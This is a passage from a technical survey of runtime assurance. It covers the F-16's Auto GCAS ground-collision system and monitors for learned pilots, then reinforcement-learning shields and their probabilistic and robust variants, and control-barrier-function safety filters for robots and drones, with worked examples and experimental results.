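According to Skoog, the engineers ranked preventing collisions third among the system's requirements, after doing no harm and not impeding the pilot's mission. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to pilots accepting the system.

Doing no harm means the system must not make a situation worse. A faulty navigation unit could lead the autopilot to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore checks the equipment it depends on and disables itself if it detects a failure. It also stays inactive during aerial refuelling and when the aircraft flies too slowly for the recovery to work.

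Auto GCAS leaves the pilot in control unless the monitor predicts a crash and its equipment checks show that the recovery is safe to fly. The usual default in runtime assurance is the reverse, with the backup acting unless the monitor can approve the primary controller's action. Leaving the primary controller in charge makes sense when it is a trained person who wants to survive, but it means the system cannot guarantee safety for every action the pilot might take.

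The second requirement, not impeding the pilot, shaped the trigger. Fighter pilots often fly low and dive at targets on purpose, so a cautious monitor would interrupt them constantly. Hobbs and colleagues cite one pilot's view that a single false fly-up (an automatic recovery when no collision is imminent) would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

To find out how late the trigger had to be, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and start an aggressive recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. The researchers measured the time available, which is how much longer the aircraft could continue before a recovery would just scrape the ground. They concluded that a fly-up would not annoy pilots if it began with less than 1.5 seconds available.

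The corresponding height depends heavily on the dive. Suppose an aircraft with its wings level dives towards flat ground at a constant speed V of 700 feet per second, or about 415 knots. If it pulls up at n times the force of gravity from a dive angle γ, it loses a height of

(V²/g) × ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)],

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. With n = 5, and ignoring the time the pull-up takes to build, this gives:

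| Dive angle | Height lost in the pull-up | Height lost in 1.5 seconds beforehand | Height below which a fly-up is not a nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 60 ft | 180 ft | 240 ft |
| 30° | 500 ft | 530 ft | 1,030 ft |
| 60° | 1,790 ft | 910 ft | 2,700 ft |

A fixed trigger height would start the recovery far too late in a steep dive or far too early in a shallow one. The 1.5 seconds must also cover every source of error. In the 10° dive, buffers for errors in the terrain map, navigation and predicted manoeuvre must together fit within 180 feet. For low-level flying, pilots can select a mode with smaller buffers, which gives them less protection.

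*Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) formalizes part of the same idea. Under its condition, a recovery is nuisance-free only if at least one control input reaches its maximum allowed value before the aircraft's closest approach to the ground, because a recovery that never needs maximum input could have started later.

The designers also had to decide whether pilots could override a recovery, which the first test version always allowed. In *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto-GCAS on civilian airliners)*, a page by the Dutch aerospace research centre NLR, Skoog recalls that even a slight override in the wrong direction took the aircraft below its minimum altitude. Those tests changed the team's view, but Lockheed Martin states that the system has an override. Pilots can also switch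 the system off, which helped them trust it, according to Hobbs and colleagues. Auto GCAS lacks complete mediation because the pilot can always bypass the monitor.

### The safety record

Shapiro reports that by the end of testing in 2010, the system had performed 1,670 automatic fly-ups over 103 flights without a failure. Even if those fly-ups were independent and representative of real emergencies, the result would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.18%.

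The latest count is at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft saved. Tal Galaor, who heads Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, gave these figures in December 2026, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). She also announced that Israel would install the system on its F-16s. The figures may be out of date, since the Air Force Research Laboratory had already given them in Castrejon's *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance*. Even so, 13 is more than the ten lives that the Air Force, according to Shapiro, once expected the system to save over the F-16's remaining service life.

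Evidence about losses is less clear. FAA VAIL Project claims that the system reduced F-16 deaths in ground collisions to zero in the eight years after its installation. That cannot be true of the whole fleet, because in April 2018 a pilot in the Thunderbirds, the Air Force's display team, lost consciousness during a manoeuvre and died in the crash.

Another F-16 pilot died in Michigan in December 2020. Air Combat Command's *ACC releases Accident Investigation Board Report for F-16 Crash in the Hiawatha* describes a night flight in which the aircraft's GPS degraded shortly after takeoff and the pilot tried to realign the navigation system in the air. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 245458* lists the aircraft as a Block 30, a version that Lockheed Martin expected to receive Auto GCAS only in 2020, so it may not have had the system. Even if it did, a navigation fault could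 have disabled the monitor when the pilot most needed it.

Other air forces have had to wait for the system. After a Taiwanese F-16V crashed into the sea in January 2026, Taiwan asked the US Air Force to speed up installation, according to a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026). The United States released new flight software for testing that July.

False activations are harder to assess because neither Lockheed Martin nor the Air Force Research Laboratory reports how many there were alongside its count of saves. The Air Force should have the data, since the requirements call for the system to record every activation.

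### Monitors for learned controllers

Auto GCAS relies on the pilot's trained judgement, so replacing the pilot with a neural network makes safety depend more on the monitor and the backup. ASTM F3269, a standard practice from ASTM International, covers runtime assurance for unmanned aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues associate it with the view that engineers should focus verification on the monitor, the switching logic and the backup. This offers a way to certify complex controllers that could not meet existing standards themselves. Black-Box Simplex, however, does not require the backup to be verified.

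The F3269 architecture allows several backups, for example separate ones to avoid the ground, other aircraft and a no-fly zone. Each could work well on its own but create a hazard when combined with the others, for instance by pulling up from a hill into the path of another aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues call the best way to combine backups an open research problem. One approach is a single integrated system, such as the Air Force's Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System, which handles both ground and mid-air collisions.

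### Learned pilots on the X-62A

The US Air Force has flown learned controllers on the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16D. *AI Just Flew an F-16 Through a Real Missile Attack*, a blog post by MiGFlug, a company that sells jet flights, reports more than 60 test flights between December 2022 and early 2026. The flights were part of a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In September 2023, AI agents flew a mock dogfight against a human-piloted F-16. In early 2026, according to the post, an AI system evaded a simulated surface-to-air missile.

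According to Castrejon, engineers safeguard this aircraft by setting limits for the AI that are narrower than the aircraft's physical limits, such as its maximum speed. If the AI goes outside them, control switches to a human, who recovers the aircraft. This reverses the arrangement in Auto GCAS, where the software is the backup for the pilot. A human backup is a reasonable way to test unfamiliar software, but it is not available on an aircraft with nobody on board.

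MiGFlug reports that the safety pilots never had to use their manual disengage switch. That record covers about 60 flights, so pilots might still need the switch on up to 5% of flights. The record also doesn't show how often the AI reached the automatic limits.

Learned software may also provide the protection. Defense Daily's *USAF Test Pilot School And Lockheed Martin Collaborate On Automatic SAM Avoidance* describes a project in which AI would steer fighters away from surface-to-air missiles, much as Auto GCAS steers them away from the ground. Unlike the ground, a missile can manoeuvre, so a single fixed recovery is unlikely to be enough. But a learned backup would itself need verification, or a monitor that can check its plans.

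### What regulators ask for

Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, review civil aviation guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and a joint process standard from the industry bodies SAE International and EUROCAE. They find that all of these place a learned component behind an independently designed monitor with hard limits and keep a human supervising. The guidance also calls for learning assurance, meaning evidence about how developers built, trained and tested the model.

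None of this was a finished certification regime in 2026. Grosvenor and colleagues describe the regulators' documents as concept papers and roadmaps, and the SAE/EUROCAE standard as still in development. Their account deserves some caution, because they work for a company whose product follows the pattern they say regulators favour. The FAA's first operational use of AI, an airspace management system introduced in September 2026, is consistent with their account in one respect, because human controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

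Conventional monitors are a simpler case. An FAA-sponsored study concludes that small civil aircraft could run Auto GCAS through autopilots that are already certified. Regulators would need assurance that the system rarely behaves unsafely and does not trigger too often in normal flight.

Evidence about the primary controller still matters when the monitor is good, because the crash rate also depends on how often the controller needs rescuing. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths of this kind. Suppose a monitor and backup together prevent 98% of crashes. If a pilot needs rescuing once in 100,000 flight hours, the aircraft crashes on average once in 5 million hours. If a learned controller needs rescuing once in 100 hours, the aircraft crashes on average once in 5,000 hours. Commercial aviation aims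 for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. With the same monitor and backup, a controller could meet that target only if it needed rescuing less than once in 20 million hours.

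## Shields for reinforcement learning

With Simplex, engineers have to design a trusted backup and work out which states it can recover the machine from, whereas software computes both a shield's monitor and its replacement actions.

Engineers mostly use shields with reinforcement learning, in which a program called the agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward after each one. It gradually learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions that earns a high total reward. The agent has to try actions to learn their effects, so it sometimes tries harmful ones. Designers can penalize harm, but the agent learns from the penalty only after it has done the harm. Könighofer and colleagues point out that even a trained agent may choose an unsafe action. A shield blocks unsafe actions from the first step of training.

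### Turning a specification into a game

Shields began as monitors for reactive systems, programs that respond continually to inputs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) adapted them to learning agents. One of its examples is a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and 1 to 2 litres per second flow in while the inlet valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The agent controls the valve and tries to save energy without knowing in advance how energy use depends on the water level, while the shield needs no information about energy.

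Engineers write the specification in linear temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators for time. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". The formula G(level < 100) forbids overflow, and

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

requires a valve that has just closed to stay closed for two more steps.

Software translates these formulas into an automaton, a machine that follows the system's behaviour step by step and enters an error state as soon as the behaviour breaks a rule. For the tank, the automaton has six ordinary states, which record the valve's setting and how recently it changed. The environment model is a second automaton with 100 states, one for each litre of water. The software pairs every state of one automaton with every state of the other. The product has 602 states, made up of 600 pairs, one error state and one state for behaviour that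 the model rules out. Since each state includes the relevant history of the valve, the specification reduces to never entering the error state.

The product defines a two-player game. One player sets the valve. The other, the environment, chooses the inflow and outflow within the model's limits and wins if the game reaches the error state. The solution to the game determines which valve settings the shield allows. For example, the shield keeps the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds, which could add six litres while nothing flows out.

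### Working backwards from the violation

Könighofer and colleagues show how software solves such a game with the example of a delivery drone on a map of square cells. Numbers mark the columns from west to east, and letters mark the rows from south to north. The wind blows from the southwest, so a drone that flies north or east may end up one cell to the northeast instead. Suppose a building fills cells 5A to 5D, the rest of the map is clear, and the drone can fly only north or east.

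The algorithm starts with the cells that violate the specification. In each round, it adds every cell from which the wind could push the drone into the current set no matter which move the drone makes. It stops when a round adds no cells, which is called a fixpoint.

| Round | Cells added | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5A, 5B, 5C, 5D | The building is here |
| 1 | 4A, 4B, 4C | Either move can end in the building |
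| 2 | 3A, 3B | Either move can end in 4A, 4B or 4C |
| 3 | 2A | Either move can end in 3A or 3B |
| 4 | None | The algorithm stops |

Cell 4D stays out of the set because a drone there can fly north and reach 4E or 5E, which are both clear. A drone in 2A is three moves from the building, but the wind can force it through 3B and 4C into 5D. The shield must therefore act in 1A. It blocks east, which could lead to 2A, and allows north, which leads to 1B or 2B.

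If D is the current set of dangerous states, each round adds every state where, for each available action, some response of the environment leads into D. The remaining states form the maximal safe set, which game theorists call the winning region. For a finite model, software can compute this set exactly, in time proportional to the size of the game.

A shield allows exactly the actions that keep the system in the winning region whatever the environment does. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that no safe shield with the same model could allow more actions. For every blocked action, they construct an environment that fits the model and where taking the action creates some risk of a violation that no later action can eliminate.

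The calculation leaves out how often each gust occurs, so a one-in-a-million gust counts as much as a daily one. The guarantee is therefore absolute, but the shield can be very restrictive.

### Listing safe actions or replacing unsafe ones

Engineers can connect a shield to an agent in two ways. In pre-shielding, the shield gives the agent a list of safe actions and the agent chooses from it. In post-shielding, the agent proposes an action, and the shield replaces it if it is unsafe. In cell 1A, a pre-shield would offer only north, while a post-shield would let the agent propose east but replace that action with north before the drone moves.

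Pre-shielding leaves the final choice with the agent, but the learning algorithm must accept a list of forbidden actions. Several popular algorithms have versions that do. Post-shielding works with almost any algorithm but complicates learning, because the reward comes from an action the agent did not propose. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the reward to the action the shield executed.

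When a shield replaces an unsafe action, the designer must decide what the agent should learn about its rejected proposal. Alshiekh and colleagues consider giving the proposal a penalty or giving it the same reward as the replacement. If it gets the same reward, the agent may keep proposing unsafe actions indefinitely, because the shield makes them harmless. Even with penalties, the final policy may contain unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training. The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the first safe one.

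### Why learning still converges

Reinforcement learning theory usually describes the environment as a Markov decision process, a set of states and actions in which the current state and the chosen action determine the probability of each next state and the reward. Some learning algorithms provably converge to the best policy in any such process.

A fixed shield preserves this guarantee. Let P(s′ | s, a) be the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and let f(s, a) be the action that a post-shield executes when the agent proposes a. (The state s here includes the shield's own state, such as the time since the valve last moved.) From the agent's side, the probability of reaching s′ is then

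P′(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, f(s, a)).

The shielded environment is also a Markov decision process, so an algorithm that converges in every such process also converges here, to the best policy the shield permits. With a pre-shield, the only change from the original process is that some states have fewer actions.

The argument holds only if the agent observes the shield's state and the shield's rule for replacing actions stays constant over time. The rule may pick replacements at random, as long as the probabilities do not change. Könighofer and colleagues also describe shields that relax their limits as the agent improves, but the argument does not cover them until their limits stop changing.

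The best policy the shield permits may be worse than the best safe policy. If the tank's actual outflow never fell below 0.5 litres per second, opening the valve at 95 litres would be safe, because three seconds could add at most 4.5 litres. A shield whose model allows for zero outflow would still block that action, however long the agent trained.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on small tasks with several learning algorithms, including a neural network that learned to drive a car around a block. The car moved 3 pixels per step on a map of 480 by 480 pixels, and its eight sensors detected walls within 60 pixels. Computing the shield took 2 seconds. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing after about 150 attempts. In a game modelled on Pac-Man, the agent had to visit every cell of an 18-by-5 maze without meeting a ghost. The shield took less than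 7 seconds to compute, and the shielded agent cleared the maze on its first attempt.

In a test on a 15-by-9 grid with a moving obstacle, the agent found the best route only when it submitted three ranked actions and received no penalty for those the shield rejected. With a single proposal, or with penalties, it settled on a worse route. The paper plots rewards without saying how many training runs each curve represents, so the test is better evidence that the method works than of how much it helps.

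### When some risk is acceptable

Often no action is completely safe. A drone cannot rule out every collision if other aircraft may behave erratically, so a shield that required zero risk would block every action. Engineers can instead set a limit on the probability of a violation. They usually apply it over a fixed number of steps, because even a tiny risk per step makes a violation almost certain if the system runs forever.

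Könighofer and colleagues describe a probabilistic shield that allows an action if the lowest achievable probability of a violation afterwards is within the limit. Software calculates this probability backwards from the last step. With no steps left, it is 1 in a bad state and 0 elsewhere. With h steps left, the lowest risk in state s is

x(s, h) = min over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · x(s′, h − 1).

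This rule has a trap, which they illustrate with a four-step task. At each step, the agent can take a safe action or a risky one that fails with probability 0.1, and the limit on the total probability of failure is also 0.1. At the first step, the shield allows the risky action because the agent could act safely from then on, for a total risk of exactly 0.1. If nothing goes wrong, the same calculation gives the same answer at the next step, since the rule takes no account of past risks. If the risky action earns more reward, an optimizer will take it all four times, and the probability of failure will be

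1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%.

The shield checks whether the agent could act carefully later but never requires it to. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge this problem but prefer the rule because the alternatives tend to be conservative or hard to compute. For example, engineers could divide the limit equally among the steps, allowing a risk of 0.025 at each. This would keep the total within 0.1, but it would ban the risky action altogether, even though taking it once is acceptable.

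### Why no probabilistic shield can be ideal

A zero-risk shield can be both safe and fully permissive. But *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) proves that for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state environment in which no shield can be both.

Suppose a gust carries a drone left or right with equal probability. On either side, the drone can then take a safe action or one that certainly fails, and the probability of failure must not exceed 0.5. A policy that fails on only one side is acceptable, but one that fails on both is not. When the drone is on the left and the agent proposes the failing action, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done on the right. If the shield allows the failing action on both sides, a policy that chooses it on both will always fail. If the shield blocks the action on either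 side, it interferes with an acceptable policy.

Heck and colleagues propose several compromises. One, the optimistic shield, keeps a running total of the risk taken. At each step, it adds the amount by which the agent's choice raised the lowest achievable risk, multiplied by the probability of reaching that step. In the four-step task, the first risky action uses the whole limit of 0.1. A second would add 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the shield blocks it. But with the gust, a failing action on either side adds only 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the shield allows it on both sides and the total risk can reach 100%.

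Their pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would act as dangerously as possible wherever the shield has not observed its actions. This guarantees safety, but in the four-step task the shield allows the risky action only at the last step, after three safe ones. In their experiments, it was about as restrictive as a zero-risk shield.

Saturated shields lie between these extremes. They are safe but could not allow any further policy without breaking the limit. In the gust example, one saturated shield allows the failing action only on the left and another allows it only on the right. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists but give no general method for computing one exactly. They start from a shield that allows only the safest actions and add permissions for choices the agent has made in particular situations. Before adding each permission, software checks that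 the worst policy the shield would then allow stays within the limit. The result depends on the order in which permissions are added, because an unimportant one added early can leave too little of the allowed risk for a useful one.

The software can learn these permissions from existing logs or add them between runs, but it must not add them during a run. If it added them after the gust, it could allow the failing action on whichever side the drone had reached, and the total risk would again be 100%.

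Heck and colleagues tested the shields on several simulated tasks. In a drone delivery task with a 20% limit, an agent that maximized reward without regard for safety gave these results:

| Shield | Probability of failure | Proposed actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% |
| Zero-risk | 0% | 20.7% |
| Fixed limit on added risk per action | 24.0% | 100% |
| Permissions added between runs | 16.0% | 53.8% |
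| Permissions from logs | 20.0% | 65.6% |

The shield with a fixed limit per action is a common heuristic, but it does not guarantee a limit on total risk. In a power-management task with a 1% limit, it left the agent with a 47.9% probability of failure. The new shields stayed within the limit but did not always allow more actions than a zero-risk shield. When the agent flew the drone at random, the new shields and the zero-risk shield allowed about the same share of actions, probably because such an agent rarely repeats a situation.

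The new shields also need more memory because they store the situations in which they allow a risk. They used up to 432 MB, while the simpler shields used at most 14 MB. In the drone task, the shield that added permissions between runs handled about 700 decisions per second, which is still fast enough for many machines, while the zero-risk shield handled 2,700.

### When the probabilities are unknown

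The guarantees of Heck and colleagues assume that engineers know every transition probability exactly. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption by estimating a range for each probability from data. Its shield guarantees the limit for every combination of probabilities within those ranges.

It does so with a violation budget, which starts at the permitted probability of failure. At each step, the agent chooses an action and also assigns a budget to every state that might come next. A bad state must receive a budget of 1, and any other state must receive at least the lowest risk achievable from it. If y is the current budget and v(s′) is the budget for the next state s′, the shield allows the choice only if

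Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′) ≤ y

for every set of probabilities P within the ranges.

In the four-step task, y starts at 0.1. The risky action requires 0.1 × 1 + 0.9v ≤ 0.1, so v must be 0 and the agent has to act safely from then on. If engineers know only that the action fails between 5% and 15% of the time, the shield uses 15% and does not let the agent take the action with certainty. The agent can still take it with probability up to two-thirds, since 2/3 × 0.15 = 0.1.

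Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy their shield allows is safe and that, under some conditions on the model, agents can achieve nearly as much reward as with any policy that is safe across the whole range of probabilities. The impossibility result apparently concerns a different kind of shield, so the two results need not conflict. In the gust example, the agent must now divide its budget between left and right before the wind blows, so the shield has advance information about which side may carry the risk.

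The agent therefore has to learn to assign budgets as well as to act. To simplify this, the implementation gives every possible next state the same margin above its lowest achievable risk. In the gust example, each side would get a budget of 0.5, so the agent could no longer choose to fail only on the left. The proof of near-optimal reward covers the full method, and the simplified version is less permissive.

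The guarantee also requires a lot of data. Suppose a model has 1,000 unknown probabilities and engineers want 95% confidence that all of them lie within their ranges. If an action has never led to a failure in 100 trials, the statistical method in the paper can only bound its failure probability at about 10%. After 20,000 trials without a failure, the bound falls to about 0.05%.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action. When data were scarce, the robust shields reduced the agent's reward, and in one task the software could not construct a shield. Agents with shields that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often earned more reward but frequently broke the safety limit when the number of samples was small or moderate. The robust shields met their limits in these tests, but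 each evaluation used only 45 episodes, 15 for each of three training runs. Even if none of those episodes failed, the result would be compatible with a failure rate of about 6%, so the evidence for a limit as low as 5% comes mainly from the proof.

The researchers collected their samples in a simulator, where trying a dangerous action thousands of times does no harm. For a real machine, engineers would need existing records or a simulator whose probabilities match reality.

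### The size and accuracy of the model

Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle models with billions of states. Even a small problem can exceed that, because the number of states multiplies with every feature added. A single drone on a 100-by-100 grid has 10,000 possible positions, while three drones have a trillion possible combinations of positions.

Engineers can often leave features that do not affect safety out of a shield's model. In the Pac-Man task of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, the maze has 28 free cells that may contain coins, which gives up to 268 million arrangements. The coins affect only the reward, so the shield can track only the positions and directions of Pac-Man and the ghost, which give 4,624 states. This works less well when many features affect safety, as in heavy traffic.

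Other environments do not fit a finite, fully visible model. Engineers can divide continuous quantities such as speed into intervals, but finer intervals mean more states. If sensors reveal only part of the state, computing an exact shield may be impossible even in principle. Software can sometimes compute a more restrictive shield that is still safe.

Errors in the model matter more than its size, because more computing power cannot fix them. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield can keep a drone out of any state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that the drone's vision system classifies an obstacle correctly.

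The water tank's shield fails if its model is wrong, as the braking monitor does on a wet road. If the inflow can reach 3 litres per second instead of 2, a valve that opens at 93 litres could add 9 litres in three seconds and overflow the tank. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, a water level that the model rules out moves the game into the special state, which counts as a permanent win for the shield. From then on, the shield blocks nothing. Engineers therefore need a separate fallback for these readings, such as shutting the inlet and raising an alarm.

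## Safety filters for robots and drones

A shield needs a finite list of states and actions, but a robot's position, speed and motor commands vary continuously. For such machines, engineers often use a safety filter, which corrects the command instead of handing control to a backup.

### The barrier condition

Many filters rely on a control barrier function, h, which assigns a number to every state of the machine. It is positive inside the safe set, zero on the boundary and negative outside. The filter allows a command only if

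dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. Far from the boundary, h is large and the machine may approach quickly. Closer in, it must approach more slowly, and at h = 0 it may not approach at all. Under this condition, h never falls below h(0)e^(−αt), which is always positive, so the machine stays in the safe set. For h to qualify as a barrier function, at least one available command must satisfy the condition in every state of the safe set.

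At each control step, the filter solves a small optimization problem:

minimize ‖u − u_desired‖² over all available commands u that satisfy dh/dt ≥ −αh.

Hsu and colleagues explain that if the machine's motion depends linearly on the command, the filter's calculation is a convex quadratic program, which computers solve quickly. Suppose a drone's controller sets its velocity directly and the drone is half a metre from a wall. If h is that distance and α is 1 per second, the filter limits the speed towards the wall to 0.5 m/s and leaves the speed along the wall unchanged.

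For the car from the first example, h = d − v²/(2b), which is the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. If the car accelerates at a, the gap shrinks at rate v and the stopping distance grows at rate va/b. The condition is then −v − va/b ≥ −αh, or

a ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

At 20 m/s, with b = 8 m/s² and α = 1 per second, the filter allows the following:

| Gap | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
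|---|---|---|
| 55 m | 30 m | 4 m/s² |
| 45 m | 20 m | 0 |
| 35 m | 10 m | −4 m/s² |
| 25 m | 0 | −8 m/s² (full braking) |

If the driver tries to hold 20 m/s, the filter starts braking gently 45 metres from the wall. The braking increases to about 6.5 m/s² over roughly three seconds, then eases as the car slowly approaches the wall. A monitor that switches as late as possible would leave the driver in control until about 25 metres from the wall and then brake at the full 8 m/s².

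Late switching gives the driver 20 more metres of freedom but makes the ride rougher. Hsu and colleagues note that if the primary controller keeps moving the machine towards the boundary, a late-switching filter overrides it intermittently, and the machine can move erratically. Llanes, Abate and Coogan (2022), in *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs*, add that it is hard to design a switching rule that acts in time.

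A smaller α makes the filter intervene earlier and more gently, but gives the driver less freedom. With α = 0.5, the filter would stop the driver from holding 20 m/s at 65 metres, and with α = 4 only at 30 metres. A larger α also leaves less room for error. When braking begins, the car has only 5 metres to spare with α = 4, compared with 20 metres with α = 1. The time between control steps limits how large α can be. A filter that acts ten times a second needs α below 10 per second, because otherwise h could fall below zero between steps.

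### Monitor, intervention and fallback

Hsu and colleagues show that very different filters share three parts: a monitor, an intervention scheme that replaces unacceptable commands, and a backup controller, which they call the fallback.

| Filter | When the monitor accepts a command | Fallback | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | The best possible control could still avoid failure under the worst disturbance | That best possible control | Switch to the fallback |
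| Barrier function | h ≥ 0 and dh/dt ≥ −αh | The command that maximizes dh/dt | Use the closest acceptable command |
| Predictive | A simulation of the command followed by the fallback stays safe and ends in a region known to be safe | Any controller the engineers supply, such as braking | Switch to the fallback |

The reachability filter solves the same kind of game as a shield, but over continuous states. For each state, it computes the margin to failure that the best control can guarantee against the worst disturbance.

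A single theorem proves all three designs safe under any primary controller, provided three conditions hold. The monitor must accept a command only if the fallback could keep the machine safe afterwards. The intervention scheme must produce an acceptable command whenever the fallback's command is acceptable. Finally, the machine must start in a state where the monitor would accept the fallback's command. The filter may never need to use the fallback. In the car example, the fallback is full braking, but the filter stops the car without ever braking fully.

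Engineers can combine parts from different designs. If the reachability margin is smooth enough, it is a valid barrier function, so a filter can have both the largest possible safe set and gradual corrections. Engineers can also train a neural network as the fallback and check its plans by simulation during operation, as Black-Box Simplex does.

### A drone that patrols a city

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) tested runtime assurance on the complete software of a drone that had to patrol a city without hitting anything or running out of battery. In the SOTER programming framework, engineers pair each untrusted component with a backup, and a compiler generates the code that switches between them.

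One backup flew the drone cautiously, and another landed it when the battery ran low. A third monitor and backup protected the route planner, where the researchers had deliberately inserted bugs. Each monitor checked at regular intervals whether any possible command could break its rule within the next two intervals, and switched to the backup if so. The battery monitor returned control only once the charge was above 85%.

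Flying between four points took an average of 10 seconds with the untrusted flight controller, which could cause collisions, 24 seconds with the backup controller alone, and 14 seconds with the protected system.

The software ran on a real drone, but the large test took place in simulation, where the drone covered about 1,505 kilometres in 104 hours. A backup took over and prevented a possible failure 109 times, and the primary controllers were in control more than 96% of the time. The drone still crashed 34 times, about once every three hours. In each case the monitor had triggered the switch to the backup, but the operating system did not run the backup in time.

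Desai and colleagues believe a real-time operating system, which guarantees when programs run, would prevent these crashes. That is plausible, but they did not test it. Their proof assumes that every component runs on schedule, and that assumption failed in the simulation even though the obstacles were stationary, the map was complete and there was no wind.

### Filters around foundation models

Researchers have recently used safety filters to protect robots that run vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) applied a barrier filter to two such models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, on a real robot arm. The arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle blocking the direct path. Software located the obstacle with a camera and depth sensor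 and enclosed it in an ellipsoid. The filter kept a second ellipsoid, around the robot's hand, from touching the first.

The researchers trained each model on 200 human demonstrations per task. In the ordinary set, people took the direct path and no obstacle was in the way. For two other sets, they replaced 150 of these demonstrations with ones that followed varied paths or steered around obstacles. They ran each combination 20 times and counted how often the robot completed the task without a collision:

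| Demonstrations | Filter | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T, sponge | GR00T, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary | Yes | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Varied paths | Yes | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Steering around obstacles | Yes | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

Without the filter, the models with ordinary training hit the obstacle in every run. With it, none of the 240 runs in these settings had a collision, which is compatible with a collision rate of up to about 1.2%. But the filter pushed the arm into positions that the demonstrations had not covered, so π0.5 with ordinary training rarely finished the task.

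The filter was still necessary with better demonstrations. Without it, the two π0.5 models with broader training avoided collisions in 80% and 65% of runs in the sponge task, and in only 50% and 35% when the obstacles were unfamiliar.

These results qualify the claim that a filter lets the primary controller ignore safety. Hsu and colleagues' proposition applies to a controller that finds the best behaviour for the machine with its filter attached. The models in this experiment imitated people who worked without a filter, so they had little training for the situations that the filter's corrections created.

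### Finding a barrier function

One line of algebra gives the barrier function h for the car, but Hsu and colleagues consider finding a valid one for complex robots an open problem. Reachability analysis offers a general method, but its computation grows exponentially with the number of variables, which in practice limits it to about six variables.

A poorly chosen h can also require more than the machine can do. Suppose an engineer ignores the car's braking limit and uses h = d − v × (1 second), so that the car must stay at least one second's travel from the wall. At 20 m/s and 20 metres from the wall, h is zero, and the barrier condition requires braking at 20 m/s². The car can brake at only 8 m/s², so the optimization has no solution and the car crashes.

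Llanes and colleagues address both problems with a backup controller. Engineers first verify a small region in which the backup keeps the machine safe. During operation, software computes boxes that contain every state the machine could reach under the backup, given limits on disturbances such as wind. The filter adjusts the primary controller's commands so that one of these boxes fits entirely inside the verified region within a fixed time. The machine can operate well beyond that region, as long as the backup can bring it back. The backup respects the actuator limits, so its command is normally a valid solution to the filter's optimization. If approximation errors leave no solution, the filter applies the backup directly.

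In a test with two 700-gram quadrotors flying in the same vertical plane, an unsafe controller commanded both to fly to the same point, and the filter kept them apart. Each calculation typically took 2.5 to 3 milliseconds, fast enough for the filter to act 100 times a second.

The guarantee in this test was narrow because the assumed disturbances changed the quadrotors' acceleration by at most 0.0001 m/s², far less than a light breeze would. The method also scales poorly because it checks every corner of a box that has one dimension for each variable describing the quadrotors. Two quadrotors have eight variables, which give 256 corners. A third would add five variables and raise the number to 8,192.

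Other researchers train neural networks to estimate safety directly from camera images. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a robot that spilled the contents of a bag while lifting it. A learned switching filter prevented the spill but also stopped the robot from lifting the bag. According to the paper, a safety estimate trained only on labels for failure and non-failure can change too late to guide gradual corrections. The filter in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) takes its constraints in ordinary language and switches to a learned safe controller when a command might break one. This could make adding a rule much easier, but Hsu and colleagues caution that filters based on learned safety estimates come with no guarantee unless something else verifies them.

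### Uncertain perception

A barrier function keeps the machine safe only if the filter has accurate information about the machine's state. Engineers can allow for a known error by assuming the worst case. If the car's distance sensor may be wrong by up to 5 metres, the filter can subtract 5 metres from every reading, which makes the car brake earlier.

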